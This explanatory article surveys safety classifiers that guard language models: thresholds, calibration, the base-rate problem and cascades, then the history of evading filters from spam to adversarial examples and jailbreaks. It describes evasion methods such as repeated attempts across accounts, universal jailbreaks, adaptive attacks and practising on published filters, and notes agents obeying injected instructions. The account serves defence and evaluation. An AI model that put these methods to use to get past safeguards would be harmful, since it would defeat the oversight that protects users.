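# Learned safety classifiers and the contest between jailbreaks and defences

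## How a safety classifier decides and why its protection is probabilistic

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, for harm and blocks those that score above a set limit. AI companies run these classifiers around their large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, because a model that can help a student with microbiology can also, to some extent, help someone make a weapon. Engineers call any such check a guardrail, whether it is learned or written as a fixed rule.

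A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these checks. The contest between attackers and classifiers resembles the older one between spammers and email filters. A classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless text, and an attacker looks for harmful text that the examples did not cover. A good classifier can therefore stop most misuse, but it cannot guarantee that it will stop any particular attempt.

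### The layers around a model

Companies combine the classifier with other defences. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards that are each imperfect but together make a model very difficult to misuse, an approach known as defence in depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out, lists much the same safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection of misuse after the fact.

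The innermost layer is the model's own training, in which developers show the model dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. On one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to handle.

An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. The same classifier can do both jobs. Checking the output is useful because an attacker can disguise a question more easily than a usable answer. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. On jailbreak attempts, the confidence of the classifiers tested generally matched their accuracy less closely for requests than for answers. Liu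 and colleagues guess that jailbreaks distort the wording of requests more than the wording of answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a classifier layer with several parts. A fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower and more capable model identifies the answer's risk category and blocks answers in the worst categories. This arrangement is called a cascade, in which a check that takes little compute passes suspicious cases to one that takes more. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds probes, small classifiers that read the language model's internal activity instead of its text. When a probe flags an answer, the system pauses it on the user's screen until a separate check confirms or dismisses the alarm.

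The outermost layer monitors accounts. A single odd question may not indicate misuse, but if a user keeps asking about the same forbidden subject, the account will reach a risk limit. OpenAI may then review the account, move it to stricter settings or ban it.

### From text to score to block

Suppose a user asks why a bacterial culture keeps dying. The question could come from a cheesemaker or from somebody with worse plans. The input classifier receives the text together with an instruction that sets out what counts as unsafe. Many classifiers are themselves language models, and a language model works by giving every possible next word a number, its logit, which is higher the better the word fits. Liu and colleagues set out the usual way of turning logits into a score. Take the logit u for the word "unsafe" and the logit s for the word "safe", ignore every other word, and compute

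score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

With u = 2 and s = 1, the cheesemaker's question scores 0.73. The classifier blocks any question that scores above its threshold, so it would block this one at a threshold of 0.7 and allow it at 0.8.

Operators usually choose the threshold by deciding what share of harmless requests they are willing to block. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the procedure. The operator scores a collection of harmless prompts, then sets the threshold at the score that only the chosen share of them exceeds. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 1%, ten score above the threshold. After that, the system blocks any request that scores above it.

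If the question passes, the model starts to answer and the output classifier checks what it writes. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a small classifier that rescores the answer after every sentence and cuts it off once the score reaches a threshold. In tests it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically about 7% of the way in. It also cut off 28.5% of harmless answers, because Na had picked a threshold that favoured early stops. The classifier takes 68 milliseconds to score an answer, while a rival that writes out its reasoning first takes about ten seconds, and few users would wait that long after every sentence.

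When a classifier blocks a request, the system can fall back to another model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers it. A cheesemaker with a harmless question and someone who intends harm would then both get somewhat less capable help.

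### Two kinds of error

A classifier can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold gives a trade-off curve. The operator can pick any point on the curve, but reducing both rates at once requires a better classifier.

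Measurements that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, made for OpenAI show what a shift of this kind looks like in a working product. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. The miss rate therefore halved, from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the false positive rate went from 1% to 4.7%. (These figures cover the trained refusals as well as the classifiers.)

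Anthropic also deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary then lands among harmless requests. These extra blocks irritate users, and two months later the company tried to reduce that irritation for biology by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. Fallbacks on biology questions dropped by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flags dangerous material, but it didn't publish miss rates from before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from better separation of harmful and harmless requests and how much came from more lenient blocking.

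Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, abbreviated AUROC. A value of 1 means that the classifier ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. But an operator uses only one point on the curve, generally where false positives are few, and a classifier with an excellent AUROC can still perform poorly there. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that read a model's internal activity, on four open language models and twelve families of jailbreak. Average AUROC reached 0.962, but with the threshold set for 1% false positives, no such detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The curve can also be very steep at low false positive rates. For one detector and one family, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

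The false positive rate also does not stay at the level the operator set, because real users write stranger prompts than the people who compile test sets. The same team set thresholds for 5% false positives on a tidy public collection of instructions. A detector called MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts that real chatbot users had typed, depending on the language model.

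### What a score of 0.9 means

A score between 0 and 1 is a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, which means, for example, that nine in ten of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Researchers measure how far a classifier is from this with the expected calibration error. They sort its verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it.

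Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open classifiers in 2024 and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on answers. Even a classifier that detected attacks well could be poorly calibrated. WildGuard had the highest F1 score on jailbreak prompts, 92.8% (F1 combines the share of attacks a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right), but its calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9%.

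Newer designs do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.75% for its own classifier against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong recent one. Na reports 4.3%, on a different set of tests. Good calibration has practical uses. When the half of cases that Na's classifier was least confident about went to another check, the error rate on the remaining half dropped from 17.2% to 5.5%. The rival that reasons before giving a verdict produces almost no intermediate scores, with 99.8% at practically 0 or 1. An operator who wants only 1% false positives therefore has almost no room to adjust the threshold, and at that setting the rival keeps about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

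Even a well-calibrated score can mislead badly, though, because calibration holds only for the mix of traffic on which someone measured it. The method of Lek and colleagues makes this easy to see. Their classifier estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe, estimates how likely it would be if it were safe, and takes the ratio. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm = ratio × (share of harmful traffic / share of harmless traffic)

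To turn the ratio into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that the two shares are equal, though they note that the real shares are often unknown. Under this assumption, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 9. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same ratio gives odds of about 9 to 100,000, so a text that scores 0.9 has roughly one chance in 11,000 of being harmful.

This is the base-rate problem, and it strongly affects how companies run these systems. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, far lower than any of the rates above.

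| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All | 5,095 | 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

Of 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, or under 2%. A company that banned every flagged user would ban more than fifty innocent people for each guilty one. At a false positive rate of 5%, a common setting in research, the same service would block half a million harmless exchanges.

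A cascade is the natural response, because the compute-intensive second check reads only 5,095 exchanges instead of 10 million. If it also catches 95% of the harm it sees, and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless cases, about 190 flags remain and nearly half of them are correct. But the number of missed harmful exchanges rises from 5 to about 10, because each stage adds misses.

### A boundary that nobody wrote down

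An ordinary permission check works differently from a classifier. When a user tries to delete a folder, the file server looks up the account on a list and allows the deletion if the account is there, regardless of how the user words anything. If the wrong person gets through, the list or the code contains a mistake that an engineer can find and correct. Some designers therefore prefer such checks to filters when the danger lies in an action rather than in a piece of text.

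Nobody can write the corresponding list for harmful text. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A rule against questions about isolating toxins would have stopped them. Developers instead collect examples of what to block and what to allow, and the training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the classifier separates the two. The boundary exists only in those numbers, so the only way to find out which side a text falls on is to run the classifier on it.

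A classifier can also learn to rely on any feature that happens to separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. Lek and colleagues found that moving a mention of credit card details to another place in a test prompt's sentence could change a classifier's verdict. WildGuard correctly passed only 77% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues' own classifier, which they designed to weigh the whole text, passed 88%. Users whose harmless requests are blocked notice this weakness first, but attackers can also exploit it, because a classifier that gives alarming words too much weight is more likely to miss harmful requests without them.

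### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People often say that classifiers are "probabilistic", and they can mean two quite different things by it.

A classifier's verdict sometimes involves chance. A classifier that writes out its reasoning picks its words partly at random, and when Na reran one on the same inputs, two runs disagreed on 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. This is a minor matter, because many classifiers have no random step and always return the same score for the same text, and operators can usually switch the randomness off in those that do.

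The protection is also probabilistic in a second sense, which concerns the guarantee and remains even when the randomness is switched off. A miss rate of 5% means that the classifier missed 5% of the harmful texts in a particular sample. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the company's safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts that red-teamers (people with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote while attempting a set of biological test tasks. This useful figure describes those prompts and, by extension, others like them.

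Suppose there are a million ways to phrase a harmful request and the classifier misses 5% of them. An attacker needs only one of the 50,000 phrasings that work, and can search for it instead of choosing phrasings at random. The 5% average therefore puts no upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

A detector can catch most attacks on average and still miss nearly all attacks of one kind. Tehabsim and colleagues report that, on the language model Llama-3 with the threshold set for 5% false positives, MTK caught an average of 74% of attacks across the twelve families. In one family, which adds a machine-made string of characters to the request, it caught only 0.2%, or one prompt in 500. The requests themselves were not unusually hard to detect. In a larger set of 850 different requests, the detector caught 0.7% with the string attached and 96.9% with it removed. These were published attacks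 that nobody had adapted to the detector, so an attacker who happened to pick that family would have evaded it almost every time.

After the team added examples of the family to the detector's reference data, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, the same change made results worse in every respect.

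### Twenty tries

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a classifier misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100.

Because of this arithmetic, testers now report results for several attempts rather than just one. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests, Astra passes only if it resists every attack the attacker is allowed. The testing company Gray Swan also allowed repeated attempts when it tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads to turn it against its user's purpose. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

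Real attempts are not independent, however, so the 64% can be too high or too low. Sending the same text 20 times to a classifier with no random step amounts to one attempt. More generally, misses cluster, as the twelve families show. If 5% of attack methods always worked and the other 95% never did, the average miss rate would still be 5%, but the chance of success would depend on how many different methods someone tried. Trying 20 variations on a single method would give a 5% chance, and trying 20 different methods would give about 64%. The 8.5% for Astra could likewise come from a chance of about 0.6% on every attempt in every scenario, or from a few scenarios in which the attack nearly always works, and a defender would want to respond to these quite differently.

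An attacker who sees which wording the system blocked can also change that part and keep the rest, so the twentieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. But each block is recorded on the account. If the company bans an account at the third block, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt gets only three attempts, and the chance of success falls from 64% over twenty attempts to 14%. Using seven accounts raises it to 66%. OpenAI lists repeated attempts and work spread over several accounts among the threats it plans for.

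The same reasoning applies to the layers. If trained refusal misses 5% of attacks and the classifier misses 5%, the two together miss 0.25%, but only if their failures are independent. If the same attacks fool both, the second layer adds nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", which is a sensible precaution. How well this works has to be measured, because multiplying the two miss rates assumes independence.

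Jailbreak attempts are not independent, most importantly because an attacker who finds a phrasing that gets past the classifier can reuse it or share it until somebody fixes the gap. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

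An attacker's expected work grows exponentially with the number of steps in an operation only if every block sends them back to the beginning, because the conversation ends or the account is closed. Suppose an operation has 50 steps and each attempt at a step has a 5% chance of success. If every block forces a restart, each further step multiplies the expected work by about twenty, and 50 steps are out of reach. If the attacker can retry a blocked step from where they stopped, the whole operation takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is tedious, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A universal jailbreak removes the difficulty in both cases. At the same 5%, it takes about 20 attempts to find, and the remaining 49 steps then need one request each.

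OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust. Both companies aim to make a universal jailbreak slow and expensive to find, and to find it before attackers do.

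## From spam filters to chatbot filters, 2004 to 2024

Before there were chatbots to defend, spam researchers were already trying to make attacks less worthwhile, because nobody could make them impossible. They calculated the trade-off for attackers twenty years ago, helped by an opponent whose motives were easy to specify. A spammer wants to sell something, but each change that disguises the sales pitch makes it sell a little less well, and beyond some point the disguise is no longer worth the trouble.

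### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The filter gains a point for each message it sorts correctly, loses one for each spam it lets through, and loses at least ten for each real email it blocks. The sender gains 20 points for each spam that arrives and loses one for each word added to disguise it, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile.

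The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, the standard method of the time. It gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks the message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. Call the excess over the threshold the gap. The sender then has a shopping problem:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total drop in the score ≥ gap

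If each added word loses the sender the same number of points, the sender adds the most innocent words first until the gap closes. If every possible disguise would lose the sender more than 20 points, the sender doesn't use one.

The filter can respond by running the same calculation backwards. For an incoming message x′, it works out which spam messages x a sender would have sent in the form x′, and adds up their probabilities:

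P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the sender would send as x′

A message that falls just short of the threshold, thanks to a few conspicuously innocent words, now looks suspicious for that very reason.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on the archive of a linguistics mailing list, which held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The spammer could only add words in one version of the experiment and only replace words with synonyms in another.

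| Filter and sender | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter's miss rate rose from about 20% to 100%, although the filter itself had not changed. The adversary-aware filter recovered all of the loss in one version and most of it in the other. But it had exact information about the sender's costs, payoffs and strategy, and Dalvi and colleagues concede that real players would have only a rough idea of these.

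A sender who expects the smarter filter will also change tactics. When the team let the two sides keep playing, with a somewhat simplified sender who could only add words, the game never settled. The sender padded spam with innocent words, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, and the sender dropped them. Because the words no longer appeared in spam, the next version of the filter rated them innocent again, and the sender went back to using them. The filter's average score alternated between two values for as long as the game ran.

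Engineers can retrain a filter to keep up with ordinary drift, the gradual change in what people write. Spammers are harder to keep up with because they change their messages in response to the filter.

### Counting the queries

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore asked how much a sender can find out by mailing test messages to an account of their own and watching which ones arrive. The attacker in their model has no need to reconstruct the filter. One message that gets through is enough, provided it is nearly as good as the message the attacker wanted to send. If a(x) is the cost of sending x instead of the ideal message, the best that any attacker can do is

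minimal cost = the smallest a(x) among all messages x that the filter lets through

Lowd and Meek treat a type of filter as learnable, in the attacker's sense, if some method always gets within a fixed factor of this minimum and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. (Doubling the vocabulary then multiplies the queries by some constant. With exponential growth it would square them.)

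For filters that add up word weights, they proved that an attacker can always evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, provided every word is equally hard to change. They also proved that determining whether a particular word affects the verdict at all can be computationally intractable. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects such a filter less than one might expect, because an attacker who can't work out how it operates may still be able to evade it with a reasonable number of changes.

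To measure how much effort the attack took in practice, the two researchers trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, then simulated the attack 1,000 times in each of six set-ups. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. More than half the time, the message that got through needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and it never needed more than 50% extra. The search could not start in between 16% and 28% of runs, because none of the changes the simulation allowed altered the filter's classification.

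Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* studied a less laborious attack than sending a quarter of a million test messages for one advertisement. The attacker finds a list of words once and adds it to every message, which makes the list a simple precursor of the universal jailbreak. Without sending any test messages, an attacker could choose words by comparing public collections of ordinary English with public collections of spam, and 150 of these words or fewer got half of all blocked spam past either filter. With test messages allowed, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because spammers had already been padding their messages this way and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam.

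The two filters also showed that a filter that is more accurate on ordinary mail can be easier to evade. The second one used maximum entropy, which sets all the weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. At the same false positive rate, it missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. But it relied on a small number of words with very large weights, so an attacker who could send queries needed to change a median of only 10 to 12 words to get a message past it, compared with 23 to 34 for naive Bayes.

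### Adversarial examples

Perhaps only filters that add up weights had this weakness. Neural networks combine the features of an input in far more complicated ways, so it was reasonable to hope they would be harder to fool.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed how to attack both kinds in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013. Their method uses the gradient, a list of numbers giving how much the score would change for a slight increase in each feature of the input. The attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score, computes the gradient again and repeats. This works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly.

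They tested the attack on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing parts of a PDF tends to break it, so the attack could only add to the file. With the threshold set for 0.5% false positives, five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the classifier could do nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real classifier, then attacking the substitute.

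The neural networks at first seemed much more robust because the attack was malfunctioning. Their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When the team added a second term that pulled each malicious file towards the typical legitimate file, the search resumed and many more malicious files got past the networks. Five years later, researchers would again mistake failing attacks for robustness, on a larger scale.

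Meanwhile, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying networks that recognise images. Given an image x, a classifier f and some wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces the wrong label:

minimise the size of r, subject to: f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its valid range

For every network and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. One network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

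Their comparison with random noise illustrates the gap between average and worst-case performance. They added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to 0%. Testing on random variations would therefore have made this classifier look fairly robust, without showing how it performs when somebody searches for inputs that fool it.

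Many of the examples also worked on networks that the attacker had no access to. A network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the examples that the team had built against a network with two layers of 200, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Attackers can therefore develop examples on their own networks and expect some of them to work on others. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, as spam research had already shown, although people often describe it as peculiar to deep networks.

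### A run of broken defences

Defences followed quickly. One approach left the image classifier unchanged and added a second network to detect manipulated inputs, much as a safety classifier is added to a chatbot. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors, some of them networks and others statistical tests, and evaded them all.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017) tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The weakest doesn't know there is a detector, the second knows the type of detector but not its exact parameters, and the strongest knows everything about it. Even against the weakest attacker, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed. Against the strongest, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

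One of these detectors was a network retrained to put adversarial examples in a class of their own. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of new attacks by someone unaware of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained network, they succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before. On small colour photographs, the detector caught only 70% of attacks even when the attacker was unaware of it, and it also flagged 40% of unaltered images.

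A different group of defences seemed to stop attackers who knew everything about the system. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that the machine learning conference ICLR had accepted that year and found that seven worked by spoiling the gradient, which attackers usually use to find adversarial examples. Some inserted a processing step with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient pointed somewhere different each time, or chained so many computations together that the gradient shrank to nothing or blew up. The adversarial examples still existed, and attackers could find them again by replacing the awkward step with a smooth approximation or averaging over many random draws. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the other failed partly.

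The paper also lists signs of the problem. For example, if an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier does better than one who can, the second attack must be flawed, because extra information cannot make an attacker weaker.

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. Hardly any defences had faced such an attack in 2017, but nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. In most cases accuracy under attack fell to that of a model with no defence. All but one of the defending teams replied, and those that did agreed that the attacks worked.

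This didn't require any new technique. Many of the original teams had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. They chose the thirteen defences to represent different basic ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, and they allow that some of the ideas may be useful in some form. The result does show that a designer's own failure to break a defence is weak evidence that it is secure. A critic needs to find only one attack that works, but the designer has to show that none does and has good reason to stop looking early.

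### Training against the worst case

One defence survived all this reasonably well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started by writing down what a robust classifier should achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples. They proposed to minimise the average error after an attacker has done their worst to each example:

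min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, x is an input with correct label y, and δ is the attacker's change, chosen from a set S of permitted changes. L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gets the answer wrong, and E is the average over examples. In the inner max, the attacker chooses δ to make the loss as high as possible, and in the outer min, the defender chooses θ to make the average of those losses as low as possible.

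In practice, the training program attacks each example using the current classifier's gradient, adjusts the classifier to classify the attacked version correctly, and then repeats both steps. Unlike training on a stored collection of attacks, this method creates new attacks against the classifier as it changes.

The method depends on the inner attack coming close to the true maximum loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. As evidence that it does, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, and it reached almost the same loss every time. Isolated points with much higher loss might exist, but an attacker who follows gradients seems unlikely to find them.

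Their best network kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, when an attacker could change each pixel only by a small amount. The CIFAR-10 figure is far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary network gets on the untouched photographs, but it held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence along with the others. The network still had 47% accuracy, while six of the seven defences that relied on spoiled gradients ended up between 0% and 9%.

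The formula makes it fairly clear why training on fixed attacks falls short. A stored collection replaces the maximum with whatever some attack found against an earlier classifier. The true maximum is at least as large and may be far larger, and the designer can't tell the difference from training. The detector that went from 98.5% to zero is the extreme case. A milder version of the problem occurs when the training attack doesn't reliably find adversarial examples, which leaves the classifier unprepared for an attack that does. Several of the teams behind the thirteen defences of 2020 had combined their own idea with Mądry-style training, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than the training alone.

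Worst-case training protects against the changes in S, but a network trained against small changes to every pixel gets only limited protection against other kinds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the method as empirically robust, but says it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Text poses a more basic difficulty because nobody knows how to write down S for a chatbot. Image researchers can define S as every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most a fixed amount, which is exact enough that they can sometimes prove no permitted change alters the verdict. For a chatbot, S would contain every way of asking for the same dangerous thing, including translations, role-play and requests spread over several messages. Developers of chatbot filters could therefore borrow the procedure of attacking and retraining, but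 not the precise objective behind it.

### The first chatbot filters

The early filters for language models came largely from content moderation, the removal of abusive posts from websites. OpenAI released its moderation model in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. It covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and returned a separate score for each category, so developers could set a different threshold for each.

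The base-rate problem also makes training examples for such a filter hard to collect. If harmful messages are rare, people who label a random sample of traffic will spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. OpenAI therefore used the current version of the classifier to pick out messages likely to be harmful or hard to judge, had people label those, retrained the classifier, and repeated the cycle. For the rarest categories, it added synthetic examples written by a language model.

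Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, used a language model as the filter. Meta took a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on roughly 14,000 requests and answers labelled by its own staff. The categories were violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. The instruction that the model reads with each text includes the category definitions, so an operator can reword or drop a category without retraining. Llama Guard replies with "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category's code. The logit formula for the score relies on those two words.

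Two more followed in the summer of 2024, and both relied mostly on synthetic data.

| Filter | Training examples | Output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model (2022) | Traffic labelled by people, some synthetic text | A score for each category |
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | About 14,000 requests and answers labelled by staff | "Safe" or "unsafe", then category codes |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | About 87,000 examples, mostly synthetic | Three verdicts: harmful request, harmful answer, refusal |
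| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Mostly synthetic | Probability of "yes" when asked if a text breaks a given rule |
| Prompt Guard (Meta, 2024) | Known attacks and ordinary text | Scores for harmless text, prompt injection and jailbreak |

WildGuard's training set covered jailbreaks most thoroughly. Its developers wrapped both harmful and harmless requests in the elaborate framing that jailbreakers use, so that the filter would not learn to equate odd framing with harm. Synthetic data made this practical, since no company has tens of thousands of such paired examples in its logs. The disadvantage is that the examples resemble what the generating model tends to write, and a human attacker may write something else.

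Prompt Guard is a smaller type of classifier, with 86 million parameters against Llama Guard's seven billion, so it can check every message with very little computation. It descends from BERT, a 2018 Google model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. A model that small contains little information about chemistry or weapons, so it mostly has to recognise what known attacks look like. In 2025, researchers got past detectors of this type by adapting their attacks to them.

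All of these filters have since been superseded. Open filters current in late 2026 include Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and ARBITER, which Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) present in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. The main change in design is that many newer filters write out some reasoning before giving a label, whereas the first generation mostly gave the label directly. ARBITER, for example, writes the best case that a request is innocent, then the best case that it is harmful, and then compares the two. Islam and colleagues argue that this helps with ambiguous requests, though they note that earlier reasoning filters did not consistently beat those that label directly. Some of the older training data is still in use, though. Islam and colleagues trained ARBITER on three collections, two of which are WildGuard's and ToxicChat, a 2023 set of prompts that people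 had typed into a public chatbot.

### High scores on fixed tests

The first generation did well on the static tests of its time, which used fixed lists of prompts collected and labelled in advance. Examples include ToxicChat, WildGuard's own test set and the one OpenAI published with its moderation model. WildGuard's developers reported that putting it in front of a language model cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. Liu and colleagues later measured a high F1 score for WildGuard as well.

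Such figures are informative about the many attackers who copy known jailbreaks from the internet. However, the people who wrote the prompts were not trying to beat WildGuard. Carlini and Wagner would class them as attackers unaware of the detector, and the 2017 detector had scored 98.5% against such attackers.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom took part in the earlier contests, complain in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that researchers working on language models had forgotten the lesson. Researchers typically tested a defence with a list of jailbreaks that had worked on some older model when the list was published, or with a general-purpose automated attack that they had not adapted to the defence. The paper calls this strictly worse than the state of adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

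Part of the explanation is how much work testing takes. Against image classifiers, a researcher could write a short program to find adversarial examples quickly. Text doesn't change smoothly, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks, and automated attacks on language models are slow. One widely used method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of about 20 word fragments. That is close to the 261,000 queries that Lowd and Meek's spammer needed in their most laborious set-up. Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people routinely outdo these programs by trial and error. A serious test of a chatbot filter therefore needed experts to work against that particular filter for days or weeks, while anyone could download a fixed list of prompts and run it in an afternoon.

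## What attackers learn from published defences, 2023 to 2026

An expert who wants to beat a particular filter needs to know something about it, and the developer has often published that information. Researchers publish papers on their defences, usually with code, and companies such as Meta and Google let anyone download whole filters. Attackers can learn from a paper what a filter checks, and they can practise on a downloaded filter with nobody watching. If the real filter is hidden, they can practise on a similar published one instead. They can also use the labelled examples released with many defences to help train a model that writes attacks.

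Few studies measure how much any of this raises an attacker's success rate, and most of those that do change several things at once.

### Knowing what the filter checks

The cleanest comparison involves MELON, a 2025 defence against prompt injection. It protects agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars. An agent may follow instructions hidden in a message it reads, so MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a dummy request to summarise whatever the tools returned. Summarising does not require sending an email. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material it read, and MELON raises an alarm.

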